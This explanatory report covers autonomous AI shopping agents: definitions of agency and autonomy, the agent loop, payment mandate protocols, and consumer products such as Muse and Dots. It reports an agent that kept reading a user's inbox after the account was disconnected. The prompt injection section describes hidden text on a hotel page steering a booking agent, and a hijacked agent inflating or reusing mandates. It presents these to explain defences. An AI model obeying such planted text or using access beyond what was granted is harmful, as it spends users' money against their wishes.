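# AI agents that plan, book and pay on their own: what autonomy means and how it is assessed

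## What makes software an agent, and what autonomy adds

An AI agent is an AI system that can produce text and also use tools to act on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. Agents write and run code, handle email and, increasingly, shop by looking for offers, choosing among them and paying. People usually call one agent more autonomous than another when it does more of this without its user, and developers, researchers and regulators have all tried to rank agents on that basis. They disagree about whether the ranking measures the agent's ability, the permissions it holds, the supervision it gets or the consequences of its acts. An agent can easily rank high on one of these and low on another.

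Suppose a user asks for two nights in Lisbon next month, with flights and hotel, for under €600. A chatbot might suggest a Friday departure, name a hotel and estimate the total. The user then opens the airline's site, finds that the fare has gone up and decides whether to buy. An agent given the same request looks up live fares, finds that the Friday flight breaks the budget, tries a Tuesday, reserves a room and pays for both. The user receives a confirmation number, but may also find that the ticket is non-refundable and for a week when they can't travel. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agents in use, describes agents as able to cause harm directly, whereas chatbots often cause it through people who act on their output.

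### How the loop works

A language model only produces text, so other software has to turn the text into purchases. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With travel tools in place of coding tools, the same loop would book the trip:

1. The software around the model assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools with the inputs each one takes, some facts about the environment and, at the end, the user's request.
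2. The model generates a response to the prompt, a step known as inference. The response is either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to outside software (here, a flight search with dates and a destination).
3. If it is a tool call, the surrounding software carries it out and appends the result, a list of fares, to the prompt.
4. The longer prompt goes back to the model, which now has the fares to work with. Its next response may be a hotel search, or another flight search on different dates.
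5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message in place of a tool call. The message may be a confirmation or a question. Either way, control returns to the user.

Developers usually add other exits. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* mentions errors and a maximum number of turns.

An agent's plan is text the model generates, like the rest of its output. Codex can store and revise the plan through a dedicated tool, and the model can change it after each new result. To make a payment, the model writes out the name of a function and the values to fill in, as it does for other tools, and has no direct connection to the bank. OpenAI's *Building agents* sets out the sequence for functions that developers supply: the developer defines the function, the model outputs a call to it, the developer's code runs it, and the result goes back into the conversation. Before the code runs,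 the developer can add an approval step, where the agent must stop until a person agrees. For websites that offer no interface to other software, the model can propose clicks and scrolls and receive a screenshot after each one.

Codex keeps track of earlier steps by sending the whole conversation again with every request. If each step adds *k* tokens (the fragments of words that models process), then *n* steps send *k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. Forty steps of 1,000 tokens each come to 820,000 tokens sent, although the last prompt holds only 40,000. OpenAI avoids most of the repeated computation by reusing its work on the unchanged beginning of the prompt. But the prompt must still fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can handle in one call. Codex therefore replaces the conversation with a shorter substitute once it passes a set length, which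 Bolin calls compaction. If the substitute left out the trip's €600 ceiling, the later steps would have no ceiling. Anything needed after the conversation ends, such as the user's dislike of early flights, has to be stored outside it.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent system into four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails it works under), the tools, and the environment (where the agent runs and which files, sites and systems it can reach). In its example of a business trip, Anthropic's model Claude can read a hotel receipt without tools but needs them to file it, and the harness may require the user's confirmation first. Much of what an agent does therefore depends on parts other than the model. Osmond and Jego go further in *Mind the Gap* (2026), a critical survey of official definitions. They argue that a state-of-the-art model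 that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older model has a great deal if it runs in a loop with permission to write to a database.

### Definitions side by side

There is no standard definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares several recent ones. A 2026 textbook requires an agent to perceive its environment, make decisions autonomously and optimize a network. A research article from the same year requires it to complete specific tasks and communicate with other agents. A booking agent that works alone would meet neither definition, because it doesn't optimize a network or communicate with other agents. Computer scientists have used the term in incompatible ways since they adopted it in the 1970s.

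Lassiter and Bent cite work by Shome and colleagues that found the same confusion among users, who were unsure what their agents could do and when they had to take over. Some hesitated to type a request because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go with it, which Shome and colleagues call "prompt gambling". The Lisbon request also puts the user's own money at risk.

Most of the competing definitions turn on two tests. Does the software work out its own steps? And does it change anything outside the conversation? The buying agent passes both and the chatbot fails both, so the informative cases lie between them. Imagine three more programs:

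- A *fare-finder* searches dozens of sites, changes the dates when prices look bad and reports the best combination. It buys nothing.
- A *scripted booker* runs the same steps in the same order every time. A language model fills in one of them, picking a hotel from ten, and then the script pays.
- A *fare-watcher* has no language model anywhere in it. It learns from past prices and buys when it predicts a low.

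*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) cites the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, where an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. A thermostat qualifies, and so does a chatbot if putting text on a screen counts as acting. Their narrower notion of a *rational* agent adds that it should choose the action it expects to score best on its performance measure, given what it has perceived and what its designer built in. This standard separates good agents from bad ones, but a thermostat can still qualify.

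OpenAI has used several definitions. An early one, in *Practices for governing agentic AI systems*, covers systems that pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision. OpenAI's guide for developers defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and excludes any application in which the language model doesn't control the sequence of steps, which rules out the scripted booker. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* excludes a chatbot that looks up the company's travel policy, even if it calls a tool to do so, because it couldn't plan a team offsite. But it counts "deep research", a product that searches the web and writes a report, as an agent. OpenAI therefore relies mainly on the first test, which the fare-finder passes.

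Anthropic began with the same test. Its *Building effective agents* (2024) separates workflows, in which models and tools follow paths that a programmer has fixed in advance, from agents, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The company's April 2026 definition keeps that idea. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published earlier in 2026, studies millions of interactions and uses a definition that makes agents easier to count: an AI system with tools that let it take actions. This definition probably includes the scripted booker, which the 2024 one excludes. The programmer Willison (2025) prefers "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (an LLM is a large language model) and complains that OpenAI keeps causing confusion with vaguer wording. Willison's version has the practical advantage that anyone who can read the code can check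 whether it applies, whereas "independently" is much harder to check.

The UK's regulators put more weight on the second test. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the country's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators. Its discussion paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) defines AI agents as "increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly impact real-world environments". Retrieving information isn't enough, which counts against the fare-finder. The regulators ask whether a service can take in data, make decisions and carry out actions. It doesn't need a language model, so the fare-watcher may qualify. But the regulators also describe agents as working in a loop of planning and acting, and the fare-watcher hardly plans, so it's unclear whether it counts as an agent.

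| Definition | Chatbot | Fare-finder | Scripted booker | Fare-watcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | If text counts as an action | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, guide for developers | No | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | No | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Willison | No | Yes | No | No |
| DRCF | No | Probably not | Probably | Probably |

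The term "agentic AI" is used even more loosely. The DRCF uses it for a system made of several agents, for instance one in which a supervisor waits for one agent to book the accommodation before it starts another on the flights. The EU's data protection supervisor makes a similar distinction. Osmond and Jego object that a single model with tools and a goal is already agentic, and that coordination among several is just an advanced feature. They seem right at least about the purchase, because the same money leaves the same account whether one agent books the whole trip or two divide it between them. Anthropic has used "agentic systems" for both workflows and agents.

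### Agency as a matter of degree

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to draw a line at all. They name four characteristics and ascribe more agency to a system the more of them it shows, especially in combination:

- *Underspecification* is how far the system can reach a goal without being told how. The Lisbon request leaves open the dates, the airline and the part of town.
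- *Directness of impact* is how far its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- *Goal-directedness* is how far it behaves as if its makers had designed or trained it for some quantifiable objective. A total below €600 would be one.
- *Long-term planning* is how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or rest on predictions about the distant future. Once the agent has bought a flight for the 14th, the hotel has to start on the 14th.

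The chatbot scores fairly well on the first of these, since it also fills in everything the user left out, and an itinerary takes some planning. It differs most clearly from the agent that buys in the directness of its impact. The scripted booker has a direct impact, but its programmer has specified nearly everything. A graded account describes such cases better than a yes or no does, but it is less useful to anyone who has to decide whether a rule covers a particular product.

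Lassiter and Bent also treat being an agent as a matter of degree, using five dimensions of what they call agenticness. Environmental interaction is the agent's understanding of its surroundings and its effect on them. Learning and adaptation is the ability to improve and change behaviour, for example by avoiding an airline that cancelled last time. Goal-directed behaviour is the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. Temporal coherence is consistency of memory, context and intent from step to step, which is needed to book the flight and the hotel for matching dates. Autonomy is the capacity to operate without external guidance. On this account, greater autonomy makes a system more agentic, other things being equal.

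### Separating autonomy from agency

Including autonomy in the definition of an agent is a problem because changing a setting can then affect whether the same software counts as an agent. Suppose the user tells the Lisbon agent to ask before every payment. The model, tools and code stay the same, but the agent no longer accomplishes the task "independently" and its supervision is no longer "limited", so by OpenAI's wordings it is less of an agent, or perhaps no longer one.

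Feng and colleagues treat agency and autonomy as separate. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers meant it to operate without its user's involvement, which can range from direct control to light supervision. In their first example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency because it can do very little, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day, working through calculations that nobody looks at. In their second, an agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has more agency than the first and less autonomy.

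The Lisbon agent's agency and autonomy can change separately. Without the payment tool it has less agency, though it may still search all night unattended. If the tool is restored and an approval step added, it regains its agency but has less autonomy. Ability is distinct from both. Feng and colleagues point out that a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and that a mediocre one can run alone on simple, well-defined tasks. They therefore regard autonomy as something developers choose, and can base a five-level scale on the user's role alone.

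Some readers will be bothered by talk of software forming intentions. Osmond and Jego object to this kind of language in official documents because, they argue, a language model performs probabilistic inference and doesn't deliberate. Feng and colleagues concede that artificial agents may have no true intentions and say that by "intention" they mean only an impetus for action. Whether the intentions are real matters little to their comparisons, which depend on which tools an agent has.

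Older uses of "autonomy" can mislead more seriously. Russell and Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions and learning. By that standard, a booking agent that works from a built-in table of typical fares isn't autonomous, even if it has run unsupervised for a year. Roboticists mean something closer to the current sense, the ability to run for a long time without a human operator. Chan and colleagues find the word too mixed for their purposes because it corresponds mostly to directness of impact but overlaps with their other three characteristics. They give factory robots as a case of autonomy without agency, since the robots work only inside the factory and affect only the product. But agency comes in degrees in their scheme, and a welding robot acts on the world quite directly, so "little agency"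 would fit better than none.

Osmond and Jego make a different argument against degrees of autonomy. They argue that autonomy is a change of architecture, from a model that answers once to a model that acts, observes and acts again in a loop. They are right that the chatbot and the buying agent differ in kind. But two buying agents with identical loops can still differ in how often they stop for human input, and Osmond and Jego's own proposed definition requires "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree. The loop explains how software can act over several steps, but not how much it does without its user.

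Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, whether human or AI. Under their definition of autonomy, a flight-booking agent has low autonomy if a supervising agent tells it what to buy and approves each ticket, even if the person who wanted the trip approved nothing.

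## How an agent carries out a purchase, step by step

Buying the Lisbon trip takes seven steps: interpreting the request, searching, choosing, filling the basket, proving authority, paying, and handling later changes. An agent could stop to ask its user a question at any step, so the same software can make the same booking with seven questions or none, depending on its settings and on what the seller and the bank require.

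### From request to receipt

The agent starts with a one-sentence request and has to turn it into search terms: an airport, a range of dates, a number of travellers and a price limit of €600. The request contains only some of these, so the agent can take the rest from stored preferences, guess, or ask. A bad guess at this stage is easy to correct but also easy to miss, because the later steps appear to go well. For example, if the user is travelling with a friend and the agent assumes one traveller, it may find a trip that is excellent in other respects but has only one place.

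The agent sends the search terms to airlines, hotels and comparison sites and gets back a list of offers. It has little reason to interrupt the user at this stage, since searching doesn't commit anyone to a purchase. But fares go out of date quickly, some sellers add charges only at checkout, and any other text on the pages enters the model's prompt along with the prices.

The agent then chooses one flight and one hotel from the list. The request gives it little guidance on trade-offs, such as whether a 6 a.m. departure is worth a saving of €40. Many people would want the agent to hand the decision back to them around this point. According to the payments-press article *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026), 56% of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

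To fill the basket, the agent sends the seller the chosen offers and the traveller's details, and the seller returns a checkout with a final total. Here the agent can misspell a name, pick the wrong month in a calendar or fail to untick a pre-ticked insurance box. This is a sensible place for an approval step, because it is often the first point when the full price is known and the last when the buyer can withdraw without paying.

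Next, the agent has to show that the user allowed this purchase. Ordinary online shopping has no separate step for this, because a person gives permission by clicking "buy". An agent's click doesn't show the user's permission in the same way. The seller or the bank can accept it anyway, demand other evidence or ask the user directly.

To pay, the agent submits the amount with a card or payment token. If the bank approves the charge, the agent receives a confirmation number and a receipt. The bank may first ask the cardholder to confirm in an app, so an agent working overnight may have to wait until morning, and the fare may expire before then. If the connection drops after the charge and the agent tries again, the user may end up with two tickets.

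The last step can come weeks later, if the airline moves the flight or the hotel cancels. The agent then needs the order number and the seller's refund rules, and it has to judge whether the original request also allows it to cancel and rebook. A request for "two nights in Lisbon for under €600" leaves that unclear, so asking the user is usually safer.

### Operating a website or using an interface

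Agents buy from sellers in two ways. In the first, the agent uses the seller's website as a person would, clicking and typing, with the user's stored login and card. This works with many shops that have not prepared for agents. The session looks to the seller like the customer's own, and the payment looks to the bank like any other card payment. Neither receives a record of what the user asked the agent to do.

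The lack of preparation also causes problems. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Become the Next Payments Customer* (2026) points out that the payments industry has worked hard to keep bots from passing for customers. Those defences may stop an agent that has its user's full permission. A redesigned page can cause the model to make mistakes. The agent's permissions are also much broader than the task requires. The login may give it access to past bookings and loyalty points, and the card may have a credit limit of thousands. Unless the user supplies a card with its own limit, the €600 ceiling exists only as an instruction in the prompt.

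On the second route, the seller provides an interface for agents. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe developed, the agent creates a checkout session with the items and the buyer's details, updates it, selects a delivery option, and completes or cancels the session. The total arrives as a labelled number, so the model doesn't have to find it in a screenshot. However, the seller has to build and maintain the interface, and there are several standards to choose from. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single standard will win. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports on one effort to make the standards work together.

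A tidy interface reduces misreadings, but a perfectly formatted order can still be one that nobody authorised. Payment protocols address that problem.

### Google's mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed digital records called mandates. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what means. It goes to the merchant's payment processor, the card network and the credential provider, which holds the user's payment details and may be a digital wallet. Either kind can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, authorising one particular checkout. Descriptions of the earlier version, such as PayPal's, use the terms "cart mandate" and "intent mandate" instead.

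If the user is present, the agent sends the finished basket to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on fixed code without a language model. The user reviews the basket and approves closed mandates with a fingerprint or similar confirmation. This step is much like an ordinary checkout, which can often replace it.

Google added purchases in the user's absence with version 0.2, for cases such as buying limited tickets the moment they go on sale. The Lisbon purchase would run as follows:

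1. The agent repeats back what it thinks it should buy and drafts open mandates. The user approves the limits on the trusted surface, which signs the mandates. They include the agent's public key, so other software can't use them. The user leaves.
2. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a record of its contents and price.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket with its own key. Each contains a hash of the merchant's record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the basket.
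4. The credential provider compares the closed payment mandate with the open one. If the payment is within the limits, it releases a payment token.
5. The merchant makes the same comparison for the checkout mandates and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor verifies that the token belongs to this checkout. The agent receives signed receipts for the order and the payment.

All these comparisons must run in ordinary code that gives the same answer every time, regardless of what the language model generates. The user still takes part, but before the search rather than after it. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, the agent has more autonomy when its user is absent, even if its written permission is stricter.

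The merchant and the bank can later use both mandates and both receipts to show which limits applied and which basket the agent bought. How much these records prove about the user depends on who signed. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two arrangements. In one, the user signs with a credential from an outside issuer that the merchant trusts. In the other, the company that provides the agent obtains consent on its own screen and signs with its own key, so the merchant has to trust that company's claim that the user consented. Neither arrangement proves that the user read the limits carefully or that the trip suits them.

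Another weakness is that the merchant, which gains from the sale, checks whether the user allowed the items. This is because AP2 protects privacy by sending the list of items to the merchant and the payment limits to the bank's side. A false check would leave evidence, because anyone who later holds both mandates can repeat the comparison. But AP2 leaves disputes to others, and whether a payment is legally authorised is a separate question.

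### Tokens in the Agentic Commerce Protocol

The Agentic Commerce Protocol puts its limits on the purchase in the payment token. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes the sequence for ChatGPT. The buyer saves a card and checks out. OpenAI sends the card details and those limits, called an "allowance," to the merchant's payment service provider, which returns a token. OpenAI passes the token to the merchant, which uses it to take the payment.

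The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* requires the allowance to state a maximum amount, a currency, one merchant, one checkout session and an expiry time. The only type of allowance so far is for one-time use. Because the allowance is limited to one merchant, a thief who obtained the hotel's token couldn't spend it at an electronics shop. The protocol also lets software attach a unique key to each request for a token, so that a retry after a dropped connection doesn't produce a second token.

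The token lets the merchant collect payment and specifies to the provider how much the merchant may charge. It contains neither the user's original request nor the user's signature, so the merchant relies on OpenAI for confirmation that the user approved the purchase. The merchant, not OpenAI, is the "merchant of record" (the business officially making the sale), so it remains responsible for refunds and chargebacks, which are payments that a bank reverses. Stripe lists delivery and refund updates among the protocol's functions, which would let the agent find out that the hotel has returned the money.

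Support also varies between payment companies. Worldpay's version accepts only guest card payments and doesn't offer 3-D Secure, in which a bank asks the cardholder to confirm a purchase.

### The card networks

Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, asks how merchants will know who placed an order. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, deals mainly with that question. The agent signs its messages to the merchant's website. The merchant can use the signature to distinguish an approved agent from an unknown bot, but learns little from it about what the agent's user wanted.

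Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, provides cryptographic evidence of the user's instructions to an agent. A person who taps a card clearly means to pay, but PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* notes that intent is no longer clear when an agent books travel on instructions from hours or days earlier. The two companies have contributed Verifiable Intent and AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, sees Verifiable Intent and AP2 as the start of a common foundation.

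Signed instructions don't keep a running total, however. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a user who allows $300 a month for groceries. Each shop would see a $70 purchase as within the limit, but the fifth in a month brings the total to $350. EMVCo (2026), a technical body owned by Visa, Mastercard and four other card networks, published a draft framework for such cases in September. Its proposed "Intent Services" would let the companies involved in a payment look up and update a shared record of what the consumer has authorised. EMVCo may also develop a marker for payments that involve agents. The draft doesn't yet require anything of merchants that sell subscriptions, as Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* points out.

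| Method | Evidence for the merchant | Evidence for the bank or wallet | Still unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website with a stored card | A valid login and card | A normal card payment | That the user allowed this purchase |
| AP2, user present | Approval of this basket | Approval of this amount and payee | That the user read it carefully |
| AP2, user absent | A basket within the signed limits | A payment within the signed limits | That the user would have chosen it |
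| Agentic Commerce Protocol | A token that works for this checkout | A maximum, a merchant and an expiry time | What the user asked for |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | An approved agent | Depends on the payment method | Whether the choice matches the request |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | The user's signed instructions | The same instructions, as far as relevant | Whether they were complete |

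### The €600 mandate in numbers

Suppose the user signs open mandates for flights and hotels only, with a cap of €600 and 48 hours to complete the purchase. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum for a payment in cents, so the cap is written as 60000. The mandates expire 172,800 seconds after the user signs. AP2 recommends the shortest period that is long enough for the purchase, and its sample mandates last an hour.

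A rule such as "flights and hotels only" is harder to express because AP2 has no standard limit for categories of goods. The agent can search first and then have the user approve a list of acceptable flights and rooms, each with the seller's product code. Developers can also define new types of limit, but a merchant whose software doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as unmet and may ask the user to return and approve the basket.

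Say that one travel agency sells flights for €410 and a room for €170. The total is €580, and the purchase can go ahead. Then the checkout adds a bag fee of €35, which brings the total to €615. What happens next depends on the rule:

| Rule | Result at €615 |
|---|---|
| The cap appears only in the prompt | Nothing outside the model prevents the payment. The agent may drop the bag, search again or pay |
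| The user approves every payment | The agent shows the new total and waits |
| The cap allows 5% extra for fees | The ceiling is €630, so the agent pays and tells the user |
| An AP2 mandate has a firm €600 cap | The credential provider refuses. The agent can drop the bag, find a room for €155 or less, or ask the user to approve €615 |
| An Agentic Commerce Protocol token allows €580 | The merchant can't charge €615 with it and needs a new token |

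If the user approved a list of items, the merchant may also have to refuse the bag because it isn't on the list. AP2 requires the approved items and the items in the basket to match one to one. The user approved two items, a return flight and a room. If the agency lists the bag separately, the basket contains three items, and the merchant must refuse it even if the cap is €700. If the agency adds the €35 to the fare instead, the items match and the cap is the only remaining obstacle.

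When the airline and hotel charge separately, a limit on each payment does not cap the cost of the trip. If the trip budget is €600 and each payment is also limited to €600, the agent could pay the airline €445 and the hotel €170, for a total of €615. The two payments could reach as much as €1,200. Separate limits of €420 for the airline and €180 for the hotel would block the €445 payment before the agent had bought anything. But they would also block €430 flights with a €150 room, even though the €580 total is within budget.

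A shared budget avoids both problems, but it makes the order of payment matter. If the agent pays the airline first, €155 remains and the wallet declines the room payment, leaving the user with a flight but no room. If the agent books the room first, €430 remains and the flight payment fails, which does no harm if the room is refundable. Getting both final totals before paying either is better still. AP2's cumulative budget covers repeated use of one payment mandate, and its item list can't span two checkouts, so it suits a standing grocery order better than a trip.

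Another gap is that AP2's budget rule doesn't subtract refunds. The rule requires *S* + *p* ≤ *B*, where *S* is what the agent has already spent, *p* is the new payment and *B* is the budget. Suppose the agent spends €580, including €170 on a hotel room, and the hotel then cancels and refunds the €170. Booking another room at the same price would bring the recorded total to €750, which exceeds the budget, so the wallet must refuse the payment even though the user would have spent only €580 after the refund. Part of EMVCo's draft is about such events after the purchase.

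Raising a spending cap can let an agent spend more than the user intended. Dakota, a company that offers spending mandates to developers, used to require customers to cancel a mandate and create a new one to change the cap, which gave the agent a fresh budget. If a user raised the cap to €650 this way after the agent had spent €445, the agent could have spent up to €1,095 in total. Dakota now lets customers amend the existing mandate and keep the running total, so the agent in this example could spend only another €205.

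### Within the limit but beyond the authority

A spending limit restricts only the price, and people usually authorise something more specific. In an example from PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), a company approves a renewal with a named supplier, and its agent finds a cheaper quote from another seller. Buying from that seller would be within the card's limit but outside the approval. The company may have chosen the first supplier for its security or contract terms, which the card's limit doesn't reflect.

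A Lisbon booking can also stay within the spending cap and still not suit the user, such as a €560 trip in a week when they can't travel or a €90 room in a town an hour away. AP2 can restrict the payment date but has no standard limit on a flight's departure date, so the agent or the user has to list particular flights instead.

Adding limits to the mandate would bring it closer to what the user meant. The user could list the hotels, the flights and the cancellation terms, but would then have done much of the choosing, and the agent would have to check with the user again whenever a listed room sold out. A loose mandate saves this work but leaves more to the agent's judgement. Paying by mandate therefore works best for purchases that are easy to describe exactly, such as a particular shoe in a particular size, and is close to its worst for a weekend away.

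### When a web page gives the orders

In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text that a model will read. This is possible because web pages enter the same prompt as the user's request and the developer's rules. Training can teach a model to give web pages less weight, but nothing in the text forces it to treat a page only as information.

Suppose a hotel's page contains a line addressed to booking assistants, in white letters on a white background, stating that the guest has already agreed to the flexible rate. A person wouldn't see the line, but the agent reads it and books the room at €185 when the same room was available for €150. With flights at €410, the total is €595, which is within the €600 cap. The merchant and the room are real, and all the signatures are valid.

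AP2's designers assume that nobody can currently prevent such attacks, so the protocol aims to limit the damage. It requires the other parties to treat every language model as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent can't change the merchant's signed price, pay a seller outside an approved list or exceed the cap without failing a check. On the website route, an agent with a stored card may face no such checks, and a malicious page could send it to a fake shop.

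The protection depends on limits the user set before the attack succeeded, but the agent drafts those limits. If the agent reads a malicious page during an early search, it might propose a mandate with a €2,000 cap and an extra merchant. The trusted surface would display these terms accurately, but the user would still have to notice them.

A hijacked agent might also try to use one mandate to pay for two baskets at €595 each, for a total of €1,190. AP2 forbids this, but it makes the shopping agent responsible for complying, even though the agent is the part under attack. As a safeguard, the documentation suggests using fixed code to inspect each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. The credential provider, the network and the payment processor may also reject the second purchase, but the specification doesn't require them to.

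## Agents that already act in the world

By December 2026, people could hand a purchase like the Lisbon trip to several consumer products, including Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots, and Instinct, from the startup Spear Street Technology. The companies promote these agents for how much they do alone. But Muse and Dots normally stop before they spend money, so they act on their own mostly in the earlier steps of a purchase.

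### Three consumer agents

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in the UK on 24 November. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that runs on its own virtual machine, in effect a private computer in the cloud, with a web browser. It can fill in forms, negotiate, and keep working after the user closes the app. The user decides which apps to connect and how much access to give, so Muse might be able to read someone's email but not send any. It can pay with Link, a Stripe wallet that generates single-use card numbers, so it can buy from ordinary websites that have no interface for agents.

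Meta says Muse must check with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. A separate system, Sentinel, enforces this rule. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse can suggest an action, but Sentinel determines whether to allow it, block it or send it to the user for approval. If a malicious hotel page misled Muse, Sentinel could still block the resulting action. However, Meta also calls Sentinel an agent, which suggests that it relies at least partly on a model's judgement, whereas Google's payment protocol uses fixed comparisons.

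It's less clear whether Muse asks about every purchase. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* says purchases and emails "can require" explicit approval, which is weaker than Meta's wording. If Muse always asks, a user who goes to bed while it is looking at flights and finds no message in the morning knows it hasn't bought a ticket.

OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September and opened them to subscribers on its $20-a-month Plus plan on 2 December. Each dot is an agent that has its own computer and works in the apps its user connects. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users that they choose what their dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists other controls, including "Custom Rules" that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts.

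Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that OpenAI launched a wallet for Dots on 13 November. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a check such as Face ID. The card network issues a token for the payment only after this approval. The wallet was initially available only to adults in the US who had a US-issued card and subscribed to Pro, which is more expensive than Plus. Under those terms, a Plus subscriber in Dublin could have a dot plan the whole Lisbon trip but couldn't pay for it through the wallet.

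Approval settings can be looser for other actions. According to OpenAI's help page on app permissions, which covers ChatGPT's connected apps in general, a user may be able to deny a proposed action, allow it once, or allow it together with future low-risk actions in the same account. Some personal accounts also offer "Always allow", which lets supported actions run without further prompts, and this can last for months.

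Product Hunt's listing for Instinct describes an assistant that people text or call to arrange bookings, rides, shopping and flights. It connects to the user's email, messages and calendars, and to the device's screen, audio and location. Early users have used it to rebook travel and cancel subscriptions, and one group used it to plan a wedding. The listing describes access as invite-only and gives no rule for when Instinct must ask the user before buying something.

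| | Muse | Dots | Instinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can reach | Its own computer and browser, plus apps the user connects | Its own computer, plus apps the user connects | Email, messages, calendar, screen, audio and location |
| What it may buy | Goods and travel online, with a one-time card | Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, at launch only for US Pro subscribers | Bookings, rides, shopping and flights |
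| When it asks first by default | Before a purchase or an email, by Meta's account | Before every wallet purchase, with a biometric or similar check | No rule in its product listing |
| What the user can change | Access for each app, and how proactive Muse is | What the dot does alone, through settings and Custom Rules; no pre-approved wallet purchases at launch | Which accounts stay connected, and whether to delete imported data |

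Disconnecting an account may not end an agent's use of it. Captain Compliance, a privacy-compliance company, reports that Claire Vo tested Instinct and found it still summarising her inbox after she had disconnected it. Another tester, Peter Yang, couldn't get it to delete his Gmail records. The team later added a setting for deleting them.

Meta has published the clearest adoption figure. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. The figure includes people who tried Muse only once, for example to plan a dinner, and doesn't show how many have let it buy anything. Wright's *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid* (2026) notes that Muse also climbed quickly to the top of an App Store list, which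 again measures interest more than spending.

### The advertised agent and the default one

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* promotes "always-on agents built to handle everything". Its first heading says the agents can work on their own, and a later one says readers are always in control. Both claims can be true if they apply to different parts of a task. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot working alone notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and reads the shop's price-match policy. It starts a refund request only "once you approve".

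Meta's Muse has the tools to send emails, sell a car and book travel, but by default it prompts the user before sending an email or moving money. Press coverage can make it sound more autonomous than this. TechCentral's *Meta’s new AI agent can spend your money on your behalf* (2026), for example, describes Muse as able to do all three autonomously.

For the Lisbon trip, either agent would by default interpret the request, search, choose and fill the basket without further input from the user. These steps are most of the work and include nearly all the decisions, but the approval screen shows only the result. Approval therefore protects users well from purchases they can recognise as wrong, but poorly from mediocre ones. For example, a user can refuse a Tuesday flight and a hotel for €580, but can't tell from the total that the agent passed over a better hotel for €10 more.

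The television example also differs from the Lisbon request because nobody asked the dot to look for a refund. Feng and colleagues assume that a user makes the initial request, but an agent that finds its own tasks also decides whether to start them. Two agents that both ask before paying can therefore differ greatly in how much they initiate. One may propose a single purchase a month, at its user's request, while the other proposes three a day on its own initiative.

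Frequent requests for approval may also lead users to give up the approval step. Ortutay and Sweet (2026) report that Visa expects people to approve most agent purchases at first. Forestell, a Visa executive, imagines that after a thousand approvals the agent asks, "Do you want me to just not check?" *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes OpenAI's similar expectation that users will eventually "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on spending, categories or time. A thousand good purchases would be decent evidence of how an agent handles groceries, but little evidence of how it would handle its first non-refundable flight.

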